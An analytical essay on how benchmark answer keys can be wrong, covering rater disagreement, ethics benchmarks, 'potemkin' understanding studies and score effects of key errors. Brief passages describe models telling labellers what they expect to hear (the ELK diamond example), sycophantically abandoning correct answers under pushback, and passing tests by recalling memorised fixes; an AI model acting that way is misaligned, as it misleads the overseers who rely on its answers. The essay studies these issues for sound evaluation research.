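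**Keeping the spread** means recording that 40% of raters chose approval, 20% gratitude and so on, and asking the model to predict those shares. This treats the concept as one that readers apply differently, and counts that variation as part of the answer. It needs far more raters. With five people, a share of 40% has a standard error of about 22 percentage points; with twenty, about 11. Turner, in *New Google Framework Challenges AI Benchmarking Norms*, reports a Google study that simulated different ways of spending a fixed budget for ratings. The researchers found that the usual one to five raters per item were often too few and that evaluators often needed more than ten. For accuracy against the majority label, however, spending on extra items helped more than spending on extra raters. Keeping the spread also preserves careless errors, because a rater who clicked the wrong box looks just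 like one who read the comment differently.

**Keeping only agreed items** assumes that the concept has clear cases and borderline ones, and that people disagree about the borderline ones. ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 short moral scenarios, is an example. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that ambiguous items were discarded and that, for instance, four of five raters had to agree. A rule like this would exclude the September comment, and probably the frost poem. But people also disagree about cases that are merely difficult, where one side is right because it has noticed something the other missed. Discarding those cases makes the questions easier, as it did for ImageNet, and this should be mentioned when the score is reported.

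A benchmark's makers can also decide in advance whose judgment counts as correct. Kucharski imagines an investment firm that trains a model to read the news as one particular economist would. She can hardly be wrong about how she reads an article, even though she may be wrong about the economy.

### Contested keys

Raters can disagree because they hold different versions of the concept, which makes it tempting to name a judge in this way. For example, two people dig a ditch for $80, one working six hours and the other two, and each is paid $40. Somebody who thinks fairness means equal shares will call this fair, while somebody who thinks it means reward in proportion to work will call it unfair and suggest $60 and $20. If the one who worked two hours has three children to feed, a third person may propose another split. All three can be attentive, informed and consistent, and still disagree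 after hearing one another out. Whoever records 0 for this item in the key is therefore choosing among versions of fairness.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that the problem has no solution for ethics as a whole. They reason that a benchmark needs a ground truth to mark answers right or wrong, and that in ethics this would have to consist of moral facts that researchers can access. Moral realists believe such facts exist, independent of anyone's opinion. Emotivists think "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, and error theorists think all such claims are false. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, so researchers who publish an ethics key assume an answer to an open question.

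They add that common substitutes for a ground truth don't work. The Moral Machine, an online game, collected people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Scoring a model against those choices measures how far it agrees with what people say, on average. Inferring from this how a car ought to behave means deriving an "ought" from an "is". Researchers also can't take an answer from the philosophers who invented runaway-trolley cases, because philosophers use such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between moral theories and design them to have no right answer.

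LaCroix and Luccioni's argument about substitutes is good, but their main argument proves less than they claim. They conclude that an ethics benchmark is impossible, but it would be impossible in the way they describe only if moral realism were false, and they decline to say whether it is. The unresolved dispute over realism shows that researchers haven't justified assuming it. In the version published in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2025, they still claim impossibility, but they introduce the section on metaethics more modestly, as showing that people take substantive claims about ethics for granted. Their fallback argument is that benchmarking ethics would fail even if there were moral facts, because the world will always produce situations absent from the training data. This argument concerns the gap between the benchmark's items and all other cases, so it would also count against a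 haiku benchmark, though mistakes about ethics do more harm.

Disputes about realism also don't change the answers to many items. An emotivist and a realist will both mark "It's fine to set fire to a cat for fun" as wrong, and differ only over what they are doing when they mark it. The ditch case is a bigger problem for a key than any metaethical theory, because people disagree about the verdict itself.

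One reply is to test a model against a named view. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves recommend claims of the form "Model M aligns with values V in context C". *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, whose scoring guidelines come openly from one worldview. In *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) separate two tasks that such a benchmark might set a model. One is to predict how the judgements of a given population would be distributed. The other is to reach a judgement from a given moral theory, with a justification that follows from the theory's principles and the relevant features of the case. Success at either task doesn't guarantee success at the other. For example, a model could accurately predict public opinion on trolley problems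 but be unable to construct a Kantian argument.

Tying a contested key to a named moral view lets people who know the view judge whether the key's answers are correct, though they may find this difficult. Kant's principle that we must not use a person merely as a means forbids pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. LaCroix and Luccioni concede that it is less obvious whether the principle also forbids diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill someone. Kierans and colleagues found no shared body of data on what each theory implies, so every team builds its own, and a model may do well on one team's version of consequentialism and badly on another's. The name can also be too broad, as with "Christian", which covers churches that disagree about a great deal. Even a good score recommends the model only to people who accept the view.

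Some researchers rely even less on the key. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) proposes comparing a model's answers with the observed spread of human values and leaving what ought to change to public deliberation. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses 2,000 items from ETHICS to test whether social pressure moves a model towards the recorded answer or away from it, and expressly does not treat the labels as moral truth. Researchers can learn that a model gives way under pressure even if the key contains mistakes, but they need a correct key to know which changes are improvements.

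Another reply is to assess moral reasoning and leave the verdict open. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, score whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, connects them with reasons, reaches a coherent judgement, and notices when it lacks information. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on a related distinction between moral performance (giving acceptable answers) and moral competence (giving them for appropriate reasons).

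Two philosophers who disagree about the ditch might well agree that an answer that ignores the hours worked is poor. But someone still has to list what a good answer contains, and that list is a key. MoReBench pairs 1,000 moral dilemmas with lists of criteria written by professional philosophers, and an automated judge decides whether a response meets each criterion. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) report that 44% of these human-written lists break MoReBench's requirement of generality, and that rewriting them to comply raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

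Zhu and Lazar also had models write lists. Lists by three leading models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points. Across 100 dilemmas and eleven models, they found 5,748 considerations that only the models had listed and 2,542 that only the philosophers had. If the models' additions are relevant, a response that raises one gets no credit for a valid point.

They conclude that models know much more about moral considerations than the original scores suggested. That may be true, but four small models covered 81.2% to 86.2% of the philosophers' points, nearly as much as the leading models, while their essays on the same dilemmas scored only 53.5% to 58.4%. Either small models have a lot of moral knowledge that they don't use, or a long list tends to cover most points no matter who writes it. The failure of generality is easier to defend as a criticism, because the requirement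 came from MoReBench itself and a critic can apply it without taking a position on any dilemma.

All these checks require a benchmark to state which version of its concept it tests. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 articles and recorded whether each did so. It found a definition in 78.2% of them and classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 41% of all the articles therefore define their concept in a widely accepted way, and 37% define a contested one. "Harmlessness", a common target of benchmarks for AI alignment, is one of the paper's examples of a contested phenomenon. These classifications also depend on the reviewers' judgment. On the 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52 across the categorical questions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so the figure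 for contested definitions is rough.

### When the benchmark changes the concept

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that over time the concept being tested also comes to depend on the benchmark. A benchmark reflects some theory of the capability it tests, if only in its choice of tasks. Researchers treat a high score as evidence of the capability in general, so developers train and select systems that score well. The successful systems, and the papers about them, then shape what people in the field think the capability is. Eventually the capability's name means roughly what the benchmark can detect. Kalaitzidis calls this loop "the circularity problem" and compares it to the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which classifying things helps create the things classified.

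Despite the name, this problem differs from that of certifying a key, which is about reasons and arises before anyone has trained a model. Kalaitzidis describes a process of cause and effect that takes years and could happen even with a key that has no errors. The careful Society member's five haiku, for example, all happened to be 5-7-5. Her answers are right, but if developers tuned their models to her benchmark for a decade, people who read mostly those models' output might come to think that a haiku is any poem in three lines of five, seven and five syllables.

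Kalaitzidis's loop also differs from Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise for it. Goodhart's law assumes that the target stays fixed, so if models produce verse about office meetings with perfect syllable counts, editors can still object that it isn't haiku. In the loop, the field's concept of haiku changes too, and after a while nobody in the field understands the objection. The benchmark would then have become something like the standard metre bar in Paris. Its answer key could no longer be wrong, because the field would use "haiku" to mean whatever the key rewards.

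Kalaitzidis's evidence is a close reading of a single proposal. In 2026 Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik published a design for systems that learn autonomously. They suggested testing such systems by how many trials they need to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of exposure they need to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that these tests measure how fast a system learns and ignore the mechanism, although the traditions the proposal appeals to, such as cybernetics, define learning by its mechanism. He may be right, but a mismatch between theory and test within one article doesn't show that anybody's concept has changed. He also says what would refute his own method for designing better tests (discussed in the next section), but the loop would remain unproved whether or not that method was refuted.

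Showing this loop would require evidence from more than one date. A researcher could collect definitions of a capability from articles written before and after a benchmark became widely used, and have readers who don't know the dates judge how closely each definition follows the benchmark's tasks. The definitions should narrow after the benchmark arrives, and narrow more among groups that use it than among similar groups that don't. Because written definitions often don't fully capture what their writers mean, it would be better to show researchers the same set of cases from outside the benchmark every few years and ask which ones display the capability. If Goodhart's law is the full explanation, their verdicts will stay much the same while models with ever higher scores keep failing those cases. If Kalaitzidis is right, the verdicts will change, and researchers will begin to regard the failures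 as irrelevant.

Drift could also mean that people had learned something. The Haiku Society presumably revised its definition for reasons that came from reading poems. The researcher would have to ask what reasons people gave for changing their minds, and whether those reasons would have been at all convincing without the benchmark.

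## When correct answers show understanding

A model can match a correct answer key by following a rule that fails elsewhere, as the syllable counter did when every haiku in the test happened to be 5-7-5. Students can do the same, but examiners can usually tell from a short exam who has understood. Mancoridis and colleagues explain why short exams work for people and what would have to be true for them to work for a language model.

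### Keystone sets

Their explanation is that people misunderstand concepts in a small number of orderly ways. Somebody who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can reveal the misunderstanding. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to a simulated algebra student, which must apply one flawed rule consistently and solve other types of problem correctly, with a threshold of 90% for both. This consistency is a design choice for a teaching tool, so it isn't evidence that real pupils make mistakes this way.

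Let H be the set of interpretations people can have, including the correct one, f*. A keystone set is a minimal set of items for which f* is the only interpretation in H that gets every item right. Suppose the Haiku Society's interpretation of "haiku" is correct and people misread the word in exactly three ways. The test has two items, the frost poem and the poem about the boss. The last column of the table is not part of the test.

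| Interpretation: a haiku is... | Frost poem | Boss poem | Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Society says it is (f*) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any poem in 5-7-5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any poem in three short lines | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any 5-7-5 poem about nature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any poem that mentions a season or its weather (a model) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Anyone who misunderstands the haiku in one of the ways humans do will misjudge at least one of the two test poems. Neither poem is enough alone, because a person who accepts anything in three short lines correctly accepts the frost poem, and one who insists on 5-7-5 and nature correctly rejects the poem about the boss. Together the poems form a keystone set, so a person who judges both correctly has understood the haiku.

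The model also gets both right, then classifies "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" as a haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them. A model has it if its interpretation matches f* on a keystone set but differs from f* elsewhere. They call each case the model gets wrong, such as the sonnet, a potemkin.

The two questions work for people only because H is small. If just twelve poems existed, there would be 2^12 = 4,096 possible interpretations, and 1,024 of them would agree with f* on both test poems. All but one of those 1,024 are wrong, but the examiner can ignore them because no person holds them. Now let L be the set of interpretations a model could have. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for models if L = H, that is, if models misunderstand in the same ways as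 people. It would be enough for no wrong interpretation in L to pass the test. But nobody has a list of L, so adding the sonnet to the test would catch this model but might miss the next one.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested models for potemkin understanding, using a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They marked the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them. They then gave each model three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly. In classification, the model judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it wrote an instance that met certain constraints. In editing, it changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance.

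GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes. When asked to complete a verse whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme.

The potemkin rate is the share of such tasks a model gets wrong after a correct definition. Since guessing gets half the classification items right, the team doubled the classification rate so that 1 means chance. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The 0.55 means the models got about 27% of the classification items wrong. Another version of the paper prints 0.44 for classification, which cannot be the average because no model's rate was below 0.47.

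The results by domain are more informative than the totals. This table averages the seven models' rates and leaves out the doubling.

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% | The study's authors |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% | Economics PhD students for classification, programs for the rest |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% | Hired psychologists |

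In classification, the models did worst where the key is easiest to dispute. One of the biases is naive cynicism, the assumption that other people act from selfish motives, which is hard to judge from a forum post. Some of that 35% may be due to errors in the key or honest disagreement about its answers. This probably doesn't explain all the failures, because in generation the order reverses and the models did worst when a program checked their work.

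Generation tasks have a different weakness: they require more than understanding the concept. One literary prompt requires an example that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". The markers judged whether responses met the constraints, so a model could write a good paradox and fail for leaving out "gravity". In game theory, a model might have to invent a game in which a player chooses one action with a given probability at equilibrium, which takes some algebra. The samples are also small. Each model generated one response per concept, so the 100% failure rates of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL in game theory are each based on at most nine responses.

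The psychologists' verdicts on generated examples have weaker support than the paper suggests. According to the main text, a majority of experts decided, but according to the appendix, six psychologists each judged two concepts for seven models. That makes 84 verdicts for 77 responses, so nearly every response had only one judge.

### Objections to the study

The sharpest published criticism is probably a post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*. Its author objects that students memorise definitions and types of problem all the time and pass exams without understanding much. Nor do Mancoridis and colleagues give any way of proving that a given keystone set is sufficient. The post also regrets that nobody set the same tasks to people, and suspects that the doubling was there to make the numbers look bigger. (The post then halves all three columns,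 although the team had doubled only classification, so its own figures of about 20% for generation and editing are too low.)

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They simulated larger keystone sets, in which a model had to define the concept and also classify several examples correctly, and then checked its answers to ten further questions. Performance improved only modestly, so the result does not depend much on using a single definition as the keystone. They also considered whether their tasks might be too hard for people, and responded with examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. But they selected those examples for that purpose, so they can't show how often people would fail on the rest.

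The missing human results are a more serious problem than the doubling, which the paper states openly. The theory defines a keystone set by what people can get wrong. If many economics students could recite the definition of Pareto optimality but misclassified a fifth of the examples, a definition would not be a keystone. The models' failures would then not be potemkins in the paper's sense, and might be ordinary student errors. According to a guess in the LessWrong post, people would fail less often than 20% to 30% of the time. That seems likely for haiku and slant rhymes, but less certain for weak dominance. Whatever people would score, an employer who wants a model to apply a concept can't rely on the model's ability to define it.

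### Models that contradict themselves

Every rate so far depends on someone's judgment of what counts as an instance. Because the study defines a haiku by its syllable count, a model that followed the Haiku Society would presumably be marked wrong for accepting the frost poem. Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't need such judgments. They asked nine models to produce five true and five false instances of each concept, for a total of 2,880 examples. Then, in a separate query, they asked each model whether its own example was an instance.

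The incoherence score is the share of its own examples on which a model reverses itself, again doubled so that 1 means chance. The overall score was 0.22, so on average the models reversed themselves on 11% of their own examples. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o 0.64. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, which is slightly worse than chance.

A reversal is evidence of misunderstanding even without an answer key, because it proves that the model made a mistake. If a model writes a pair of words as a slant rhyme and later denies that they are one, it was wrong on one of the two occasions, whichever interpretation is correct. Reversals on 11% of examples mean that at least 5.5% of the models' productions and verdicts, counted together, were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because a model that repeats a mistake doesn't produce a reversal. The syllable counter would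 score zero for incoherence even if it misjudged every senryu in 5-7-5, so consistency is hardly any evidence of understanding.

The bound also requires each example to have one right verdict. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the classical theory of concepts, in which necessary and sufficient conditions determine what a word applies to, and notes that philosophers developed serious alternatives only from the 1970s. The single f* of Mancoridis and colleagues requires a yes or a no for every case, though nobody has to be able to state such conditions. If a poem is truly on the border between haiku and senryu, a model that answers yes one day and no the next may be reading it as sensibly as the Society does.

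Another of the team's procedures relies on a key only at the start. They took questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and kept those that a model answered correctly according to MMLU's key. The model then did the following:

1. It wrote five related questions on the same concept.
2. It answered each one.
3. It produced a second version of the answer with a subtle error in it.
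4. In a new query, it judged whether each answer was correct.

The altered answers are meant to catch a judge that approves everything. Any verdict other than the expected one counts as a potemkin. Overall, 31% of verdicts were potemkins, which gives a rate of 0.62 after doubling. If MMLU's key were wrong about a question, the model would not have passed a genuine keystone, but it would still have disagreed with itself later.

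Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection is mistaken, and that mistakes shared by the answer and the judgment go uncounted. The argument holds for plain reversals, but two features of the procedure could inflate the count. The prompt tells the judge to accept an answer only if its reasoning is completely correct, so a strict judge may reject a right answer because its explanation is careless. The count also rises when a model tries to insert an error, fails, and then rightly accepts the answer, though the failure may reflect poor execution rather than a misunderstanding of the concept.

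The two measures also rank the models very differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest incoherence but were among the three models with the lowest rates in the MMLU procedure, and Claude's rate of 0.36 was the lowest. Gemini 2.0 Flash had low incoherence (0.09) and the highest MMLU rate (0.86). If both measured how well a model understands concepts in general, one would expect their rankings to agree more closely.

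A model can also contradict itself for reasons unrelated to the concept. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests models on statics, the branch of engineering that deals with forces in structures at rest. It shows a model a student's correct work along with a question in which the student asserts that it is wrong. Three models with openly published weights rejected correct solutions to 34.6% of the problems they had solved themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems on its own, but its accuracy fell to 78.0% when the student pushed back. The paper attributes such reversals to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is talking to them. A model that gives way like this may still know how to analyse a truss. Sycophancy explains the incoherence test less well, because nobody in that test was pressing the model to change its answer.

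### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the original study of 32 concepts on the models of 2026. The nearest thing to a replication is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which applied the method to ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns one grid into the other, then applies it to a new grid. The study tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to an input.

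The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five of the other tasks on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles the team made by hand, the models passed all five on 1% to 8%. Some of the drop comes from requiring five passes at once, since a model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 was the weakest of the five models at ordinary solving, yet it passed all five tasks nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

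Beger and colleagues also compared the programs with the models' other answers. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the wrong answer agreed with its program only 21.1% of the time on the public puzzles. They take this as direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure. The percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that is right about every case must disagree with every wrong answer. Some wrong answers could agree only because "correct" here means that the program passed the puzzle's published examples. The better evidence is that models got other tasks wrong even when they had written correct programs. A person who could write the rule as working code would presumably make fewer such mistakes, though here too nobody measured people on the five tasks.

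A further experiment suggests that unreliability explains a good part of the failures. The team retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tasks. Giving it each of the five tasks once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it one task five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Without the invention task, whose results were noisy, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. On this evidence, newer models still fail to use rules they can state, but it is hard to say how much of this comes from a gap between stating and using rules and how much from mistakes they would also make when repeating a single task. Most of the models also ran on low reasoning settings, so the results may understate what they can do.

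PotARCin also has an answer key. A small set of example grids usually fits more than one rule, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that a pair marked invalid may follow another rule that explains the examples equally well. They therefore describe the judging task as a test of adherence to the intended rule.

### The discriminative validity test

Mancoridis and colleagues look for failures after a model has passed a benchmark, whereas Kalaitzidis proposes examining the benchmark before any model is tested on it. His method has four steps: state the capability that the benchmark is said to measure, extract the theory behind that claim, work out what a system would need under that theory to have the capability, and ask whether the benchmark could distinguish such a system from one that takes a shortcut. The last step is the discriminative validity test. A benchmark fails this test if a system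 without the target mechanism can pass the benchmark, or if the benchmark can't single out a system that has the mechanism.

A keystone set satisfies a mild version of this test, which requires ruling out only human misreadings. Kalaitzidis's version is far stricter. No fixed list of yes-or-no questions can satisfy it on answers alone, because a program that merely stores the right answers will also pass. Kalaitzidis therefore recommends experiments that interfere with the system. For example, if a theory holds that learning works by correcting errors through feedback from the environment, the evaluator should cut off the feedback and see whether the system stops adapting. A system that had merely absorbed the skill in earlier training would carry on as before.

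This is good advice for anyone who already knows what the mechanism is, but with the haiku, the mechanism is in dispute. Take the benchmark of five haiku in 5-7-5, plus limericks and ballad stanzas. A member of the Haiku Society thinks that understanding a haiku involves recognising an image of nature or the season. The syllable counter passes without doing this, so she concludes that the benchmark fails. The teacher who learned the 5-7-5 rule thinks that counting syllables is the mechanism. He sees no problem with the counter's high score, because he thinks the counter has the mechanism. They apply the same test to the same ten poems and reach opposite results because they began with different theories of the haiku.

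Kalaitzidis acknowledges in his limitations that the method presupposes claims about mechanism rather than behaviour, and theories from which one can derive requirements. In his example, autonomous learning, the traditions he draws on disagree about what learning is. In cybernetics it requires a feedback loop, while in sociocultural theory it requires activity that people carry out through tools, signs and social relations. He regards disagreement over such derivations as a finding because it reveals competing interpretations. That is fair, and an explicit theory is easier to criticise than one left implicit in a choice of ten poems. But the evaluator still relies on a prior grasp of the concept, now to supply the theory rather than the answers, and the test can't show that the theory is correct, just as a score can't show that the answer key is correct.

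### Correct use as understanding

Some might reply that looking for a mechanism is a mistake, because understanding a concept is just using it correctly across enough cases. Mancoridis and colleagues are closer to this view than their talk of facades suggests. In their theory, a model understands a concept if it agrees with f* on every case, however it gets there, so only a wrong answer can be a potemkin.

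Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, takes the opposite view, that AI systems have many useful capabilities but appear to lack understanding. He holds that understanding occurs when a speaker puts concepts into words and the listener recovers roughly the same concepts. He argues that current models leave the human listener to supply the meaning. The forum post *Against LLM Reductionism* describes and opposes a related complaint that a model may just be matching patterns or retrieving answers from an enormous look-up table.

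The behavioural reply deals fairly well with the table. A table can hold ten thousand answers, but a vocabulary of 1,000 one-syllable words can fill the seventeen places of a 5-7-5 poem in 1,000^17 = 10^51 ways, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A system that correctly judged whichever new poems people brought to it could not be looking them up, so it would have to respond to something about the poems themselves. Someone who shares Roitblat's view can still ask whether that something is a concept, but it becomes harder to say what the system is missing and how anyone would notice.

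Deciding how many correct answers are enough is harder. If the items are random draws, n correct answers in a row rule out an error rate above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so sixty in a row make an error rate above 5% unlikely. But a random sample of poems may include very few on which different rules would give different answers. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) recounts the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's principle that nobody should attribute an animal's behaviour to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. By the same principle, a model that gets all ten of the Society member's poems right should get credit only for counting syllables.

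Kalaitzidis also uses behaviour as the final test. He says his framework should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict how systems behave in genuinely new conditions at least as well as his mechanism-based criteria do. This seems the right way to judge between the two approaches. Knowing the mechanism is valuable because it helps predict behaviour in cases nobody has tested, and where it doesn't help, those who judge understanding by behaviour can ignore it without losing anything.

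## What errors in the key do to scores

The haiku benchmark whose author counted syllables had two wrong answers among its ten. A model with perfect judgement lost two marks because of them, while a model that counted syllables lost none. The effect of a faulty key depends on how many answers are wrong and on whether the models tend to make the same mistakes as the person who wrote it.

### The expected score

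Suppose a benchmark consists of yes-or-no items, each with one right answer. Let e be the key's error rate, the share of items it gets wrong, and let a be the model's true accuracy, the share of items the model answers correctly. Suppose also that the two kinds of mistake are independent, so the model is right equally often on items where the key is wrong and items where the key is right.

The model's answer matches the recorded one if both are right, which has probability a(1 − e), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e. With only two options, two wrong answers must be the same. So:

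Expected score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 6% of the answers in a key to two-choice questions are wrong, a perfect model scores 94%, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 85.2%, and a coin flip still scores 50%. Errors in the key therefore lower the scores of models that do better than chance and raise the scores of models that do worse. They also shrink the differences between models. An error rate of e multiplies each difference by 1 − 2e, so here a 10-point gap in true accuracy appears as 8.8 points.

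With four options, two wrong answers can differ. If the model's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, a mistaken answer has a one-in-three chance of matching a wrong key:

Expected score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/3 = e/3 + a(1 − 4e/3)

The model that is right 90% of the time now scores 84.8%. Errors are probably not spread evenly across the wrong options, since exam-writers often include one tempting wrong answer, which can mislead the key-writer too. If models that erred always chose the same wrong option as the key-writer, the two-option formula would apply again. When the answer is a number or a formula, independent mistakes rarely coincide, so the expected score is close to a(1 − e).

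### Copying the key-writer's mistakes

Independence is often the wrong assumption. Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes-or-no items and its key is wrong on six of them.

| Model | Right on the 94 sound items | Right on the 6 faulty items | Right in all | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 94 | 6 | 100 | 94 |
| Makes the key-writer's mistakes | 94 | 0 | 94 | 100 |
| Right on 90%, independently of the key | 84.6 | 5.4 | 90 | 85.2 |

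A developer who chose between the first two models by score would pick the one that is wrong six times. She could not tell this from the scores, since 100 looks better than 94 and a perfect result seems to leave nothing to investigate.

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, made the general point about training, rather than testing, in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. Developers who want a model to answer questions truthfully train it to agree with human labels. A model that predicts what the labeller would say fits those labels at least as well as a truthful model, and better wherever the labeller is wrong. In the report's main example, people use a camera to monitor a diamond. If a thief has fooled the camera, the labeller records that the diamond is safe, and the truthful answer counts as an error.

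A model can learn to imitate a key-writer even when that isn't the goal of its training. It may have learned from the same textbook that misled her, or its training data may have included the benchmark with its answers. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) examined MMLU, the collection of exam questions from which Mancoridis and colleagues drew items. In professional law and formal logic, models matched the key about as often on faulty items as on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the answers. They may be right, but their faulty items include badly worded questions, and a model can sometimes guess what such a question was meant to ask.

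SWE-bench Verified gave models real software bugs to fix and graded each fix with hidden tests, which served as the answer key. Some tests required details that were missing from the task description. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass such tests. A model that remembers the original fix can supply details that even a skilled programmer would have trouble guessing.

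### When rankings survive

Under the independence assumption, expected scores rank models correctly as long as fewer than half the answers in a two-option key are wrong, or fewer than three quarters in a four-option key. Errors still make the ranking harder to detect, because they shrink the gaps between expected scores while chance continues to affect the observed scores. With a 6% error rate in a two-option key, an evaluator needs roughly 29% more items to detect the same difference in accuracy, since 1/0.88² ≈ 1.29.

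FrontierMath is a good test of how errors in the key affect scores, because its original key had so many. It is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a second version in June, after an audit that addressed "small but critical errors" in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems, out of the original 350. All the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed similar.

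The ranking probably survived because of the format. A model submits a short program that returns an exact answer, often a whole number, so a mistaken answer has almost no chance of matching a mistaken key. If errors fall evenly, each model loses the same fraction of its score. In the worst case, where none of the 42% could be answered to the key's satisfaction, models with true accuracies of 80% and 60% would score about 46% and 35%. Anyone who read those numbers as the share of hard mathematics the models could do would have been badly wrong, but would still have put the better model first. (Some of the errors may have been slips of wording that a good solver could see past, in which case the loss was smaller.)

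A much lower error rate can change a ranking substantially if all the models score near the top. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites another team's revision of GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. About 5% of the questions were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score in the comparison before the revision and the second-highest after it.

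Faulty items can change how models rank. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are faulty, and model A correctly answers 940 of the sound items while model B correctly answers 912. A is clearly better, but if A matches the faulty keys 10 times and B matches them 40 times, A scores 950 and B scores 952. Once most models are right on nearly every sound item, the faulty ones account for much of the remaining difference in their scores. DeepSeek-R1 may have been losing marks for correct answers, but a change of rank does not prove this, since some of the invalid questions may have had no correct answer.

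Reports of large changes in rank can be misleading, however. Gema and colleagues report that the largest version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to first on MMLU's virology questions once they left out the faulty items. But the 16th place was among all the models on a public leaderboard, and the first place was among only ten. Among those ten, Llama began eighth, with 57% to the leaders' 60%, and finished tied for first with three others at 93%. On the 43 sound items, 93% is 40 right answers, one more than the models in fifth place got. The faulty items did make these models look worse at virology than they were, but the order of the ten depends on one or two questions.

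Key errors can't explain another of the team's figures. On human sexuality, an older GPT-4's score fell from 91% to 43% when the team counted only sound items. If the model got 9 of 100 questions wrong, an evaluator would have to delete more than 80 of the 91 it got right to lower its score that far. A fault in reading the model's answers seems more likely.

Their count of the errors themselves is better supported. Fourteen experts examined 5,700 questions, 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and traced them to their original sources where they could. They found faults in more than 9% of this sample, which gave an estimate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark after weighting by subject size. Of the virology questions, 57% were faulty and about a third had the wrong answer recorded, often because of a slip in copying from a textbook. The key for one formal logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as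 correct and the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong.

### Why hard benchmarks collect errors

MMLU's makers mostly gathered existing exam questions. When makers instead write questions that current models cannot answer, the way they choose questions can concentrate errors in the key. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Its first filter rejected any submitted question for which leading models' answers matched the contributor's (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

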